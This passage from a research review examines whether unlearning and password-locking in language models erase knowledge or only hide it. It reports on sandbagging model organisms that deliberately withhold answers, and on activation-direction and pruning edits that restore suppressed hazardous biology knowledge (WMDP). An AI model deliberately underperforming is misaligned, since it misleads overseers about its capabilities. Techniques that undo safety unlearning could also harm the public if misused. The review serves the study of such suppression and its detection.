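These transformers were trained on artificial data designed to meet the theory's conditions. For a more realistic test, Palit and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights, which recalled 87% of a set of 422 real-world facts. They fine-tuned it on one of two sets of new facts. The first described invented people with random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The second named the manufacturers of real products. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

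The old facts appear in many wordings, which left no obvious set of hidden states to average, so the researchers edited the weights instead. The change that training makes to a weight matrix can be split into a sum of pieces, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. The researchers removed the largest piece from each of the model's 112 attention and feed-forward matrices. As a control, they removed a random piece of the same size from each matrix.

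| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Largest pieces removed | Random pieces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The largest piece accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change, yet removing it restored most of the lost facts. It also lowered recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% for the invented people at step 400. But the edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. The researchers compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of the new facts. For the products, when both recalled 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model 73%.

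Further training on the invented people brought back some of the old facts by itself, but further training on the products never did. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name hints at its maker, just as a car model's name hints at the carmaker. If so, the shared direction keeps helping with the new answers, and training doesn't reverse it. Two datasets can hide old facts through the same kind of shift, even if further training on only one of them brings the facts back. The datasets also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

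### From forgetting to deliberate suppression

In these models, the old facts became inaccessible as a side effect of learning new ones, whereas unlearning trains directly on the facts it is meant to remove. In the associative memory, a fact's key overlaps completely with itself but only partly with the keys of other facts, so training on a fact directly can change it much more than training on its neighbors. Unlearning might therefore produce both a common shift and considerable damage to individual facts. Palit and colleagues' theory makes a shared lock plausible for unlearned models, but their experiments do not test for one.

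Łucki and colleagues looked inside the unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B that they also fine-tuned. At each layer, they identified a direction associated with the unlearning and removed it while the model was answering, without changing the weights. In a separate test, they pruned the model by zeroing weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

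| Model | Before | One direction removed per layer | Selected weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 54.0% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 40.4% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 50.7% | 50.4% |

Removing different directions at different layers fully restored the RMU model's score. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text toward one fixed vector, so the method was designed to create something close to a shared direction. But earlier work that removed the same direction at every layer reached only 54.2%, so the direction seems to change between layers. The result doesn't show whether the separate directions are successive forms of one signal or several different signals.

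The NPO model regained less than half of what it had lost, which fits its slower recovery under fine-tuning. But removing the directions also lowered its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so damage from the edit may explain part of the shortfall.

Pruning affected 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. In a model of this size, even 0.9% is more than 60 million weights. Both tests measured recovery in biology, so they don't show whether the same directions or weights were suppressing cybersecurity abilities.

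Internal tests can also easily miss knowledge, as they did with the RMU model. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read its answers from the intermediate layers, the best layer gave 31.8% accuracy, close to guessing. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a method that looks for signs in a model's internal states that it knows an answer. The method scored 0.93 on a password-locked model, where about 0.30 is typical for unknown answers, but only 0.46 on an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, down from 0.91 before unlearning. The paper describes this loss as erasure, but Łucki and colleagues fully recovered the RMU model's knowledge without changing its weights, which suggests that RMU had made the knowledge unreadable without removing it.

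In one of the paper's experiments, RMU removed only cybersecurity knowledge from another model, but the biology score also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and the chemistry score from 0.76 to 0.51. RMU may therefore suppress several subjects partly in the same way, although general damage to the model could also explain the drops.

### Neurons that hide instead of erasing

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, asked whether unlearning weakens the signals that support a forgotten answer or adds new signals against it. They used Llama and Qwen models with about 3 billion weights and had them unlearn facts about celebrities. For each neuron, by which they mean a single number in a hidden representation, they calculated

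influence = activation × rate at which the answer's probability rises with that activation

A neuron has a positive influence if it supports the forgotten answer and a negative influence if it opposes it. Erasure should reduce the positive influences, while hiding should leave them mostly intact and add negative ones. Yang and colleagues tested unlearning methods including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. With most of the methods, the added negative influence was larger than the lost positive influence. They call the neurons that add this negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons".

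They also checked whether intermediate layers favored the correct answer or a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, some layers favored the correct answer only about 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Always choosing the answer those layers did not favor would have been right about 80% of the time, so unlearning had not erased the information about the correct answer from them.

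To see whether the hiding neurons made recovery easier, the researchers added a penalty to gradient difference that discouraged new negative influence. They then retrained the Llama models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Llama reached 48% after ordinary unlearning and 15% after unlearning with the penalty. Qwen reached 28% and 5%. Preventing the hiding neurons from forming thus made the unlearning harder to reverse.

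Their test with unrelated data is less convincing. The researchers tested only questions that the unlearned models had answered wrongly, so accuracy started at 0%. Each question had three options, so a model that began to guess at random would score about 33%. After training on 1,000 general instructions, the Llama models unlearned with existing methods scored between 14% and 33%, which is no better than guessing.

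The study also doesn't show that one set of neurons hides every fact. It averaged each neuron's influence over all the forgotten facts, so different neurons could be hiding facts about different celebrities. With gradient difference, the hiding neurons were mainly in the part of attention that determines which tokens the model attends to. That part contributed little to the shift in Palit and colleagues' transformers. Zheng and colleagues emphasize the lowest layers, whereas *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning left hidden states almost unchanged in the first two-thirds of the layers and altered them sharply only after that. These findings don't contradict one another, because the models and training methods differed, but they give no reason to expect a suppression mechanism in the same place in every model.

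### One direction for several subjects

Password-locked models allow a more direct test of whether different subjects share a direction. Le and colleagues locked models on pairs of question sets drawn from school science, a second science test, and WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They derived a direction from one set and used it to edit the model's activations on the other. Across four model sizes, this recovered an average of 91 to 98% of the lost accuracy. A direction derived from the tested set recovered about as much, while a random direction recovered about 6%.

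Within these models, the lock was clearly shared across subjects. But each model had learned to withhold both subjects in a single training run. When the researchers transferred a direction between separately locked models, it recovered only 48 to 76%.

The method of locking mattered more than the subject. A direction taken from a model prompted to withhold answers recovered about 0% of the hidden ability in a model with a fine-tuned lock. The two models' directions were nearly perpendicular. If two subjects in one model were locked by different methods, the locks might therefore share very little.

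A follow-up paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), proposes that in these locks, early layers write a signal to withhold along one direction, and a later layer reads it when the model chooses an answer. If so, changing the signal should work only after the last early layer has written it and before the later layer reads it. In 28 of 33 runs, an edit at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy. This failed in every circuit-broken model, where many layers rewrite the whole hidden state and there is no single signal to change.

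Withholding can also involve many parts of the network. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* examined models instructed to answer incorrectly. It compared the activity of their attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer. Groups of heads that normally varied together became less closely connected in all four models, with all four ways of defining the groups. Switching off the heads that had changed most recovered more accuracy than the average from switching off random heads. This fits a change spread over many heads better than a single faulty part, although one signal could have affected them all.

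Finding a direction that restores an ability does not prove that the lock lies along it, because an edit can push a model toward correct answers in a way that has little to do with how the model was withholding them. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) constructed directions from correct answers alone, without observing the models when they were answering honestly. In six locked models, these directions raised average accuracy on school science from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the honest models. Yet they were nearly perpendicular to the directions that separated honest from withheld answers.
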